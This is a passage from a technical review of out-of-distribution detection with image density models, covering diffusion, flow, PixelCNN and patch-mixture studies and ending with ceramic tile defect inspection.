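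In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models give the highest density. Their method generates an image in the usual way until it reaches a chosen noise level, then follows a fixed path towards the most probable clean image instead of continuing to add random variation. The path leads to the exact maximum only if the data are Gaussian, so it is an approximation for real images.

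The method still found images with far higher densities than ordinary generation does. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, Karczewski and colleagues compared each result with 512 ordinary samples that started from the same noisy image. None of those samples had a higher density, at any of the noise levels they tried. This doesn't prove that the method finds the highest density possible.

The search produced blank images when it started from high noise, cartoon-like drawings when it started from moderate noise, and blurred pictures when it started from low noise. The larger models were trained on faces, churches and ImageNet, a broad collection of everyday photographs. None of the training sets contained cartoons. A cartoon has large areas of even colour separated by clean edges, so it resembles an image made mostly of flat patches.

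Karczewski and colleagues then tested blur directly by blurring each of 192 test photographs of faces, at 256 by 256 pixels, at six strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. A patch mixture could behave differently, as the example with a sharp-edge component shows. The test also covered only faces, and face photographs of this size have large smooth areas, where fine detail lowers the likelihood.

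They also compared the likelihoods with each image's PNG file size, which is smaller for simpler images. Across all 1,344 images, blurred and unblurred, likelihood had a 97% correlation with simplicity measured this way. The heavily blurred images widen the range of both measures, so the correlation may well be lower among ordinary photographs alone.

A diffusion model's density is an estimate, so such comparisons could be unreliable. Karczewski and colleagues computed the density in two ways for 512 generated images from each of two CIFAR-10 models. The correlations between the two estimates were 0.996 and 0.999, so the ranking depends little on the method of calculation.

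In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to output the negative log density directly, given a noisy image and the amount of noise. Training the network to remove noise accurately fixes how the density changes when the image changes slightly, but this leaves the relative densities of separate regions undetermined, since there may be no training images along the path between them. The network is also trained to predict how the density changes with the amount of noise. Strong noise merges the separate regions, which links their densities. At the highest noise level the distribution is almost Gaussian, so its known entropy can set the overall scale.

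They tested the method on two zero-mean Gaussians with different variances in 1,000 dimensions, a case much like a patch mixture. Training with both goals recovered the right density, but training on noise removal alone did not. On ImageNet images of 64 by 64 pixels, the network reached 3.36 bits per dimension. Other models in their comparison range from 2.99 to 3.81, but differences in image preparation and calculation can shift these figures by 0.5 or more.

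The ranking of the photographs matched the pattern in patch mixtures. Heavily textured images had the lowest densities and sparse images the highest. Brightness had little effect, but the density fell as the dynamic range, the span from dark to light, increased. Two networks trained on separate parts of the dataset gave nearly identical log densities to each image, so the ranking does not come from memorising particular training images. It could still come from a bias in the networks' design, which was the same for both.

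The study also qualifies the idea of a typical set. Under a single Gaussian, the log densities of all samples lie close together. An image of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each has 12,288 dimensions, so the log densities would have a standard deviation of about 78 nats, or less than 0.01 bits per dimension. Guth and colleagues found instead that the log densities of real photographs covered a broad range, following a skewed curve known as a Gumbel distribution.

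A patch mixture has a similar spread of densities because each component has its own shell of typical patches, and these shells lie at very different densities. An image with an unusually high density may therefore still be typical, which complicates the typicality tests some researchers have proposed. Guth and colleagues also report a very tight inverse relation between density and volume. Sparse images have higher densities than textured ones but occupy much less volume.

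The same pattern appears in a simpler form in an older kind of neural model. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Neural Rendering Generative Models*, trained a coarse-to-fine image generator on CIFAR-10. Among the 25 images with the highest likelihoods and the 25 with the lowest, those with dull backgrounds tended to score higher than those with high contrast. The likelihood depended mostly on the squared difference between the image and the model's reconstruction of it, which is small for a low-contrast image close to the average picture because such an image is easy to reconstruct.

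Sketches and artistic renditions can also get very high likelihoods, even when the training data contains few of them. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022) reports this for DenseFlow, a normalizing flow. In contrast, a density model trained on greyscale ImageNet photographs in *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) assigned low density to noise-like synthetic images. The unfamiliar images that a density threshold misses are therefore mostly simpler than the training data.

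### Good average scores with poor samples

A model can also assign high likelihood to test images even if nearly everything it generates is noise. This has a different cause from faded images scoring too high, though the two are easy to confuse.

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe the construction. Let p be a good density model and q a bad one, such as white noise, and combine them as

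0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)

Samples from this mixture come from q 99% of the time, so nearly all of them are noise. But the mixture's density at any image is at least 0.01 p(x), so its log-likelihood is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, lower than p's. Theis and colleagues note that the log-likelihoods of different models on CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of nats.

Diluting Zoran and Weiss's patch mixture with 99% noise would lower its average log-likelihood of 164.52 nats by less than 3%. That percentage depends on the brightness scale, so differences between models are a better measure. The mixture scores almost 49 nats higher than ICA, and after dilution it would still score at least 44 nats higher.

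The diluted model would also remain useful for restoration. Given an ordinary patch, Bayes' rule assigns it to p with probability

1 / (1 + 99 q(x)/p(x))

In a mixture of 1% image model p and 99% noise q, if log p(x) exceeds log q(x) by 50 nats, the posterior weight of p differs from one by about 2 × 10^−20, so the noise has almost no effect on denoising. Good denoising therefore does not show that a model's samples look natural. A model can also produce excellent samples but assign low likelihoods to new photographs. Theis and colleagues give the example of a model that stores its training images and returns them with imperceptible noise.

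A faded patch has a high density but lies in a region so small that the model almost never generates it. By contrast, each noisy image in the diluted model has a low density, but there are so many of them that together they hold 99% of the probability. The high average likelihood comes entirely from the ordinary test images and doesn't depend on any noisy image scoring highly.

Dilution can still weaken a detector. In the two-component example, strong noise scores 95 nats below typical texture. Suppose q is exactly the distribution of that noise. Mixing it in at 99% weight lowers the texture's score by 4.6 nats and raises the noise's score from −66 to about −14, which cuts the gap to 38 nats. The average score over normal test patches would fall by less than 5 nats, so someone monitoring only that average could easily miss the 57-nat loss of separation.

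## Why can images from another dataset outscore the training images?

Like faded or blurred images, unaltered images from a different dataset can score higher than the training images. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that neural density models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10's test images. Models trained on the clothing in Fashion-MNIST likewise assigned higher likelihoods to the handwritten digits in MNIST. A detector that flags low densities would reject ordinary images resembling the training data before it rejected most of these outside images.

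The models were densities over whole images, but the result also matters for patch mixtures because later experiments traced most of the likelihood to relations between nearby pixels, and a patch mixture models only those relations.

### Lower variance around the same mean

Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the reversal to the means and variances of the two datasets. SVHN images have nearly the same average as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around it, so they lie closer to the middle of the learned distribution.

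For a single Gaussian with mean μ and covariance C, the argument is exact. The average log density over a dataset with mean m and covariance S is

constant − ½ tr(C⁻¹S) − ½ (m − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(m − μ)

The trace tr(C⁻¹S) sums the ratio of the dataset's variance to the model's variance in each direction. For the training data it equals D, the number of dimensions. A second dataset with the same mean and 20% less variance in every direction has a trace of 0.8D, so its average log density is 0.1D higher than the training data's. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, the difference is 307 nats. Fading a patch raises its score for the same reason.

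Nalisnick and colleagues extended the argument to versions of Glow whose transformation changes volume by the same factor for every image. They concluded that if the density of the transformed variables is log-concave (its logarithm never curves upwards), SVHN would outscore CIFAR-10 whatever the model's parameters, so more training would not remove the reversal.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, showed that the failure can occur without a neural network. They fitted one multivariate Gaussian to whole images of 32 by 32 pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and SVHN as the OOD set, its AUROC was 0.02, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. The neural model PixelCNN++ scored 0.16 on the same pair. The Gaussian also failed on SVHN when they fitted it to faces (0.03) or to TinyImageNet (0.00). When fitted to CIFAR-10, it did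 rank CelebA faces as less likely than CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 0.77.

A patch mixture with one component is a single Gaussian fitted to patches instead of whole images, so it should have the same weakness. Extra components change how far other images can outscore the training images. Under a single Gaussian in D dimensions, no image can outscore the average training image by more than D/2 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension, because the log-density at the peak is only that far above the training average. Models that adapt to each part of an image don't have this limit, and they show larger gaps.

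### A model that sees only nearby pixels

Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether local detail causes the reversal. They started from PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, which predicts the pixels one at a time from left to right and top to bottom. The density of an image is the product of the predictions:

p(x) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | all earlier pixels)

The local model keeps the product but predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels within a horizon h. These are the h pixels immediately to its left and the pixels in the h rows above that are within h columns on either side. With h = 3, each prediction uses 24 pixels.

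The local model's first layer is a convolution over a 7 by 7 window, with a mask that hides the current pixel and all later ones. An ordinary PixelCNN stacks more such layers, and each one widens the area that can influence a prediction. After its first layer, the local model uses only 1 by 1 convolutions, which process each position separately, so its predictions depend only on the visible pixels in that window. Both models describe each pixel value with a mixture of ten logistic distributions, which are bell-shaped curves rounded to whole brightness levels.

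Zhang and colleagues trained both models on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10. The table gives bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher likelihood. KMNIST consists of handwritten Japanese characters.

| Training set | Test set | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (ID) | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (ID) | 2.78 | 2.89 |
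| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |

SVHN also scores higher than CIFAR-10 under the local model, and the gap is slightly larger, at 1.12 BPD compared with 0.99 under the full model. Both gaps exceed the 0.72 BPD that a single Gaussian allows, so low variance around a common mean does not fully explain them. A PixelCNN can predict a narrow range of values in an even area and a wide range in a textured one, which further raises the likelihood it assigns to smooth images. A patch mixture adapts similarly when a compact component, rather than a diffuse one, accounts for most of a patch's likelihood.

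Access to distant pixels helps the full model mainly on its training dataset, CIFAR-10. It improves the result there by 0.13 BPD, compared with 0.02 on CelebA and not at all on SVHN. Similarly, widening the horizon of the local model trained on Fashion-MNIST from h = 2 to h = 5 improved its result on Fashion-MNIST from 2.93 to 2.88 BPD, but worsened it on MNIST from 1.48 to 1.51 and on KMNIST from 2.43 to 2.47. With h = 1 all three results were poor, so a model needs some context to capture even local detail.

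A compression test showed that images from different datasets share this detail. The local model trained on CIFAR-10 compressed full-size ImageNet photographs to 3.24 bits per dimension (BPD), compared with 5.12 for PNG. When trained instead on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the model reached 3.29 BPD, so training on a different dataset did not make compression worse.

If local detail hides the difference between datasets, removing it should reveal the difference. Zhang and colleagues assume that the full density is proportional to the product of a local density and a non-local one. Dividing the full density by the local density then leaves the non-local part, up to a constant that does not affect the ranking. They compared this ratio with plain likelihood by AUROC, adding Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets:

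| ID set | OOD set | Full likelihood | Full divided by local |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.113 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.602 | 0.949 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.074 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | 0.361 | 1.000 |

This strongly supports the explanation, because the ratio uses no extra data and no knowledge of the OOD sets. It is also a problem for patch mixtures, which resemble the denominator and so lack the part of the density that separates these datasets.

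Unlike the EPLL, the local model gives a true density over images, and its input includes overall brightness, so its bits per dimension do not apply to a patch mixture. But its 4 by 7 window fits inside an 8 by 8 patch, so a patch mixture can use the same local relations.

### Networks trained on different datasets agree

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) came closer to the patch setting in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, where they trained a small version of Glow on 8 by 8 patches cut from images. Its likelihoods had a rank correlation above 0.95 with those of Glow networks trained on whole images. Rank correlation compares only the order in which two scores place the images, and 1 means identical order.

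Schirrmeister and colleagues tested an even cruder score. They took the difference between each pixel and the average of the pixels around it, estimated how often each size of difference occurs, and added up the log probabilities over the image. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 images, this score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihood, even though it contains no information about objects and little about texture beyond smoothness.

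The training set also had little effect on how networks ranked images by likelihood. Glow networks trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a very broad collection of small pictures, produced almost identical rankings, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair. This held even for SVHN, which contains only house numbers, and CIFAR-10, which contains only animals and vehicles.

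The remaining differences between the two networks' densities are still informative. Schirrmeister and colleagues divided the density from a CIFAR-10 network by the density from the Tiny Images network, so an image scores high only if it is more likely as a CIFAR-10 picture than as a picture in general. They also tried the part of Glow's likelihood from its final, coarsest scale. The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID set. LSUN contains photographs of scenes.

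| OOD set | Plain likelihood | Ratio to Tiny Images model | Final scale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.939 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.668 | 0.600 |
| LSUN | 0.693 | 0.892 | 0.828 |

The improvement is large for SVHN and modest for CIFAR-100, whose photographs have the same kind of local detail as CIFAR-10's. The reference model must also be the same type as the model it corrects. Dividing Glow's density by that of a PixelCNN++ trained on Tiny Images gave only 0.166 on SVHN, because the two kinds of network raise the likelihood of smooth images by different amounts. Tiny Images is a convenient reference for this test because both CIFAR datasets were drawn from it.

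Why would a flow learn generic detail when its training rewards only the likelihood of CIFAR-10? Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside the layers of RealNVP, a relative of Glow. Each layer leaves some pixels alone and uses them to transform the others:

new value = (old value + t) · exp(s)

In each layer, a small network computes the shift t and the scale s from the pixels that the layer leaves unchanged. The log-likelihood includes the sum of all the s values, so training increases s. A large s would normally move the other pixels' values far from the centre of the flow's Gaussian, which lowers the likelihood. The network can avoid this by making −t a close prediction of each old value, so that the shifted value is near zero before it is scaled. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when these networks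 can predict the pixels missing from their input.

In the usual design, the visible and hidden pixels alternate like the squares of a chessboard. Every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and in almost any picture their colour is a good prediction of its own. A RealNVP trained only on clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits as well as those of clothing. The values of the scale s were largest in plain backgrounds and other areas of even colour.

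Kirichenko and colleagues then hid the entire top or bottom half of the image, which should have made copying impossible. The first layer predicted badly, but later layers reconstructed the hidden half almost perfectly, even for digits. This happened because the first layer had stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer used it, which they call co-adaptation. Co-adaptation is specific to flows, but a patch mixture also uses neighbouring pixels, since its covariance matrices record how well each pixel predicts the ones beside it.

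### Rival explanations

Shared local detail explains how a model can assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images, but researchers disagree about whether those likelihoods are errors. If images of house numbers had higher density than CIFAR-10 images even under the exact distribution that produced CIFAR-10, the problem would be the rule that flags low-density images, and improving the models would not help.

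Under the typical-set explanation, a correct density can be higher for house numbers (SVHN) than for training images, because house numbers lie, like the flat patch under a Gaussian, in a region of high density but negligible volume. Wang and colleagues tested this idea using a variational autoencoder, which builds images from a short list of random numbers, as the true source. They created outliers by setting half of those numbers to zero. The outliers had higher densities than normal images under the true source, and also under a PixelCNN++ trained on 80,000 normal images. The experiment proves that a correct density can rank outliers first, but it doesn't show that this happens with SVHN, because the test outliers were near the centre by design.

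A related explanation appeals to entropy, which measures how varied a source is. For images from a source Q and any model density p,

average log p = −H(Q) − KL(Q‖p)

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A source with low entropy can thus have a high average likelihood even if the model fits it badly. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, attribute this account to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021). Low entropy is not enough by itself. A source that always returned the same picture of random noise would have the lowest entropy possible, yet a model of photographs would give that picture a tiny likelihood. The divergence must also be moderate, and shared local detail is what keeps it so.

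Kamkari and colleagues use dimension instead of entropy. An image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can change it and still have a plausible image of the same kind. They give the example of a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The first has weight 1 − δ and is wide (standard deviation σ) in two directions and thin (ε) in the third. The second has a small weight δ and is wide in one direction and thin in the other two. The second has the higher peak density whenever ε < σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, its peak density is about ten times that of the first, although only one sample in a thousand comes from it.

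To test this on images, they estimated the dimension from a trained flow by counting the directions in which its output responds noticeably to small changes in its internal variables. Under a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST, MNIST digits had higher likelihoods than clothing but lower dimensions, as predicted. Their detector accepts an image only if both values are high. Compared with likelihood alone, it raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, and from 0.391 to 0.655 for CelebA. These scores somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because they use the best pair of thresholds at each false alarm rate, and choosing that pair requires OOD images. Choosing thresholds this way also guarantees that the detector never scores worse than likelihood alone.

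In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute the higher scores to errors in the models. They assume that the source of CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, so the true density of house numbers is zero. They admit that nobody can test this assumption.

A model can assign higher likelihoods to OOD images than to normal ones even if its error is very small. Suppose the true source picks one of a million normal images with equal probability and never picks any of 10,000 OOD images. A model that moves 1% of the probability to the OOD images makes each of them slightly more likely than each normal image, but lowers the average log-likelihood of normal images by only 0.01 nats. With 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% is enough, and the loss is 0.0001 nats. No ordinary test of fit would detect this. Smooth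 images could plausibly be such a small group, since there are far fewer ways to arrange pixels smoothly than to arrange them in a texture.

Kamkari and colleagues object that OOD images also outscore the model's own samples, which they consider inconsistent with poor fit. This objection does not seem decisive, because in the example with a million images, 99% of the model's samples are normal images, and each is less likely than any OOD image.

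Some findings do separate the explanations, though none settles the matter:

- If the reversal came from the true density, the type of network should make little difference. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions, which process small neighbourhoods, with layers that connect every pixel to every other. On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the AUROC rose from 0.15 to 0.81, although the fit worsened from 2.9 to 4.8 BPD. This favours an explanation based on the model's preferences, at least for one pair of simple greyscale datasets.
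- All the accounts based on simplicity predict a one-way failure, and that is what happens. A Glow trained on SVHN detected CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.983.
- When the low-level differences are small, the reversal should disappear. Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 classes with no similar class in CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. PixelCNN++ then had an AUROC of 0.49 and the single Gaussian 0.56, so both were close to guessing.
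- Kirichenko and colleagues could train flows to give one dataset high likelihood and another low likelihood, so the networks are capable of the distinction. This says little about the true density, because lowering the density of a region that holds almost no probability costs almost nothing either way.

The evidence for shared local detail as the explanation is clearer for patch mixtures. Photographs of animals and house numbers both contain flat areas, gentle shading and plain edges, so the two sources overlap in their 8 by 8 patches, even though they may not overlap as whole pictures. A perfect patch density would still give these patches a high likelihood, because they are common in the training images and vary little. Low variance, low entropy and low dimension are different ways to describe why a dataset with many such patches gets a high average score. Estimation error may add to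 the reversal, but the reversal can happen without it.

### No detector works against every source

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also proved that for any detector that scores each image on its own, even if it has a perfect model of the ID source, there is some OOD source against which it does no better than guessing.

Many different images usually share the same score, so the proof constructs a source that produces each score exactly as often as the ID source does but chooses differently among the images that share it. Any threshold therefore flags the same fraction of images from both sources. The construction only requires that the score not identify the image almost completely, and this holds in practice because the score is a single number summarising thousands of pixels.

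In one illustration, the in-distribution (ID) source is a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. Moving each sample onto a diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre produces an obviously different source, but every sample has the same density under the Gaussian as before.

A patch mixture of zero-mean Gaussians gives a photograph and its negative the same scores. The negative replaces each brightness v with 1 − v, which turns a mean-removed patch x into −x. A zero-mean Gaussian gives x and −x the same density, so every patch keeps its score. The mixture's AUROC for telling photographs from their negatives is therefore exactly 0.5, however well it fits and however one combines its scores.

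Detection can still work despite the theorem, because most conceivable sources of OOD images never occur. But a claim to detect OOD images is incomplete without a statement of which kinds. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath add that a likelihood ratio is the best possible test when its reference model matches the actual OOD source, but loses power against other sources.

### When a better fit detects worse

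*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), takes the criticism further, arguing that deciding whether an image is OOD requires comparing its density under the OOD source with its density under the ID source. A density model trained on ID images estimates only the ID density. Flagging images with low ID density is equivalent to making the comparison if the OOD density is the same everywhere, but nearly all images drawn from such a uniform density would look like noise.

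Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number instead of an image. ID values come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD values from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct ID density flags values far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. If the model's mean is moved far to the left, it fits the ID data terribly but flags the largest values first. That is the best strategy against this OOD source, so the AUROC rises to about 0.92.

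Likelihoods also depend on the level of detail being modeled. Suppose a training set has the same number of images for each of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. Dogs and cats are then equally common when counted by breed, but not by species. If each species instead supplies half the images, divided equally among its breeds, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A density rule then treats dogs as more suspicious, even if the model has learned the breed frequencies correctly. Li and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that a detector should model only the distinctions its user cares about. The same problem affects textured patches, which come in far more varieties than smooth ones.

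Li and colleagues then looked for the conflict in trained models. In the first experiment, they used a Gaussian mixture to model the features that a ResNet-50 classifier computes for a whole image, rather than pixel patches. The mixture had one component for each ImageNet class and a covariance matrix estimated from the training features. They gradually replaced that matrix with the identity matrix, which has no correlations between features. The likelihood of ID images fell steadily, while detection of ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes, improved at every step.

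The second experiment used RealNVP flows of several sizes, trained on CelebA faces, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The flows with the worst fit were poor at detecting OOD images, so some improvement in fit helped. Beyond a certain point, however, the AUROC fell as the likelihood of faces continued to rise. Another test used a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet, with its training loss as the score. Detection failed badly on the Textures dataset, and the model could often restore noisy texture images accurately despite never having trained on them.

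The experiment with features does not suggest an easy fix for patch mixtures. If every zero-mean component had the identity matrix as its covariance, the density of a patch would depend only on its contrast, and flatter patches would still get higher density. The experiment's warning about fit does apply to patch mixtures, though. A mixture that gives held-out patches a higher likelihood, as the Student-t version did, may not detect unfamiliar images any better.

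## Which unfamiliar images do patch mixtures catch in tests?

Direct tests are scarce. Researchers have used patch mixtures to find defects on textured surfaces, and stacked versions of them to pick out unfamiliar digits and clothes. There seems to be no published test of a pixel patch mixture on the standard dataset pairs, such as CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so it is only a prediction that such a mixture would rank house numbers above animals.

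*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) is one of two papers that come close to testing patch mixtures, though it apparently fits whole images. It tests a Gaussian mixture and probabilistic PCA, a single Gaussian with a simplified covariance matrix, on the usual dataset pairs. When trained on Fashion-MNIST, neither model gave MNIST digits the inflated likelihoods that neural models give them, so plain likelihood could detect the digits. This result may not carry over to patches. A mixture over whole images records where clothing normally appears in the frame, but a patch mixture ignores position, so it could give digits high likelihoods because they leave more plain background than clothes do.

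In *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020) separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN. They trained a network to estimate the gradient of the log density at several noise levels and recorded the gradient's length at each level. Their method can then fit a Gaussian mixture to these lengths for normal images, rather than to patches.

### Stacked patch mixtures

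The nearest thing to a direct test on unfamiliar objects comes from Gepperth and Pfülb (2021), in *Image Modeling with Deep Convolutional Gaussian Mixture Models*. Their model stacks several Gaussian mixtures, and the lowest one describes patches. One version works as follows on a picture of 28 by 28 pixels:

1. Cut out 8 by 8 patches, moving two pixels at a time. This gives 11 × 11 = 121 patches.
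2. Fit one mixture of 25 components to the patches from all positions.
3. For each patch, compute the probability that each component produced it. The picture is now a grid of 121 positions with 25 numbers at each.
4. Join these 3,025 numbers into one vector and fit a second mixture, of 36 components, to the vectors from all training pictures.

Other versions use different patch sizes, add a third mixture, or insert pooling steps that keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. All the mixtures are trained together by gradient descent from random starting values, each to maximise its own likelihood. Unlike Zoran and Weiss's components, these have free means and diagonal covariance matrices, so no single component models correlations between pixels. Because the means are free, fading an image can lower its score, which doesn't happen under a zero-mean mixture.

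Any layer can serve as the detector. If L is the layer's log-likelihood for an image, the rule flags the image when

L < mean(L) − c · sd(L)

where the mean and standard deviation come from the training images. A larger c flags fewer images. In a lower layer, the same rule applies at each position, so it can also mark the part of the picture that looks wrong.

Gepperth and Pfülb trained the models on classes 0 to 4 of MNIST and tried to detect classes 5 to 9, then did the same with Fashion-MNIST. They used the log-likelihood of the highest layer and varied c from −2 to 2. The deep convolutional versions, whose lowest layer works on patches, performed best on both datasets. Deep versions without patches, in which the first mixture covers the whole picture, consistently performed badly. The paper presents these results as curves and gives no AUROC values.

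The probabilities passed between layers are a likely explanation. They add up to 1 for every patch, however badly it fits, and one of them is usually close to 1. The second mixture therefore receives something like a map of labels, where each label identifies the best component at that position. If the first mixture covers the whole picture, the map has only one position. An unfamiliar digit then gets a label like any other digit, and the information that it fitted badly is lost. With 121 positions, an unfamiliar digit can still produce an unusual map.

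The success of the convolutional versions is thus evidence that modelling how patches fit together helps. It provides little evidence about the usefulness of the patches' own likelihoods, because the highest layer doesn't receive those likelihoods.

### Which layer detects best

*A new perspective on probabilistic image modeling* (Gepperth, 2022) compared the layers directly, using classes 1 to 9 as normal and class 0 as the outlier, again on both datasets. The highest layers detected outliers best, and the paper gives AUROC values only for them. The lower layers usually describe small patches, so patch likelihood did worse than a density over the whole arrangement in the only test that compared them.

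The table shows the average AUROC over repeated runs for the seven versions Gepperth tried. Version A is an ordinary mixture over whole pictures.

| Version | Mixture layers | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.954 | 0.622 |
| B | 2 | 0.933 | 0.722 |
| C | 2 | 0.942 | 0.743 |
| D | 3 | 0.925 | 0.681 |
| E | 3 | 0.928 | 0.749 |
| F | 4 | 0.841 | 0.681 |
| G | 4 | 0.774 | 0.627 |

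Gepperth concludes that depth improves detection on Fashion-MNIST. The figures only partly support this, because the gain comes with the second layer and almost disappears in version G. On MNIST, the single mixture did best, though Gepperth suggests that MNIST may be too simple a benchmark. Even the best result on Fashion-MNIST leaves about one pair in four in the wrong order. Class 0 in that dataset is T-shirts, which resemble the shirts and pullovers among the normal classes, but Gepperth reports comparable results with other classes as outliers.

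The paper also compares version E with three sum-product networks, which build a density over the whole image by mixing densities of the same pixels (sums) and multiplying densities of separate groups of pixels (products). On MNIST, the three networks scored between 0.906 and 0.918, close to version E's 0.928. On Fashion-MNIST, they scored 0.392, 0.485 and 0.571, compared with version E's 0.749. Two of the three therefore ranked T-shirts as at least slightly more normal than the clothes they had trained on.

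Gepperth chose version E because of its results on this same task and tuned the sum-product networks by a similar search, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. The gap on Fashion-MNIST is still far larger than the variation between runs, which was below 0.02 for every model. Both datasets show centred objects on a plain background, which makes the normal arrangement easy to learn. Photographs, where an object can appear anywhere and at any size, would be a harder test.

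### Defects on textured surfaces

Detection is easier in factories, because normal images all show the same material. *TEXEMS* (Xie and Mirmehdi, 2007) used patch mixtures to inspect ceramic tiles with random patterns such as imitation marble. Although no two tiles are alike, they contain similar patches. Training needed only five clean tiles and no examples of defects.

The method fits a separate 12-component mixture to 5 by 5 patches at each of four image sizes. Each size is half the previous one, so the patches are about 5, 10, 20 and 40 pixels wide in the original tile. In the greyscale version, each component has its own mean patch and full covariance matrix. In the colour version, the pixels within a component are independent, and each pixel has its own mean colour and covariance between the colour channels.

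A patch's novelty score is its negative log-likelihood. To set the threshold, Xie and Mirmehdi sorted the scores of the clean training patches into five clusters and took the cluster with the highest average. The threshold lies two standard deviations above that average. At each image size, the defect map D is zero where the score stays below the threshold and otherwise equals the excess. The maps from neighbouring sizes are then combined as

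√(Dₙ Dₙ₊₁)

which is zero unless both sizes raise an alarm at that place. The average of these combined maps is the final result. In one example, the step removed false alarms that had appeared at only one size. Ehret and colleagues point out that a hypothesis test on the mixture could turn such a map into a detector, which would also allow control of the number of false alarms.

Xie and Mirmehdi tested the two versions on different sets of tiles, which factory experts had labelled. The defects included cracks, pinholes, bumps and printing errors.

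| Version | Clean tiles | Defective tiles | Defective tiles caught | Clean tiles accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 561 | 457 | 92.6% | 89.8% | 91.1% |
| Greyscale | 453 | 1,059 | 95.9% | 89.5% | 92.7% |

The two greyscale rates and the tile counts imply an accuracy of 94.0%, which doesn't quite match the reported accuracy. The table also isn't a fair comparison of colour and greyscale, because the tiles differ.

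Almost half the tiles in the colour test were defective, so the accuracy makes the colour version look more useful than it would be where defects are rare. If one tile in a hundred were defective on a real production line, the colour version would catch about 9 of the 10 defective tiles in every 1,000. It would also wrongly reject about 101 of the 990 clean ones, so more than nine out of ten rejected tiles would be fine.

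In a second experiment, Xie and Mirmehdi tested new textures using 28 collages made from photographs of materials such as food, fabric, sand and metal. Each collage had a background of the texture the model had learned, with a disk, square, triangle or rhombus of a different texture covering half the area. They chose pairs of textures that looked alike. The colour version was 90.9% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The greyscale version was 79.1% accurate when applied separately to the red, green and blue channels, and 84.7% accurate when these were first converted to three uncorrelated channels. Some of the evidence for a new texture is therefore in how the colours vary together, which a greyscale patch mixture cannot use.

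The defects the method found included missing print. A blank area consists of flat patches, which are the most likely patches under a zero-mean mixture. But Xie and Mirmehdi kept each patch's brightness and colour and let the components have free means, so a blank area can stand out by being the wrong colour. They could rely on brightness because they had corrected the images for uneven and changing lighting. In ordinary photographs, brightness varies too much for this to work as well.

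These results come from a narrow task. A mixture trained on one kind of marble only has to model that marble, so it can give cloth or sand a low density. When the training photographs are varied, the mixture has to give marble, cloth and sand a fairly high density, so a new texture is less likely to stand out. Later defect detectors often still model patches, but they use features from a trained network instead of pixels.

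### The same patches in a different order

A patch mixture cannot detect a change to an image that does not alter its patches. One example is swapping the diagonally opposite quadrants of a 256 by 256 pixel photograph. If the photograph is a portrait, a person would see immediately that the result is wrong.

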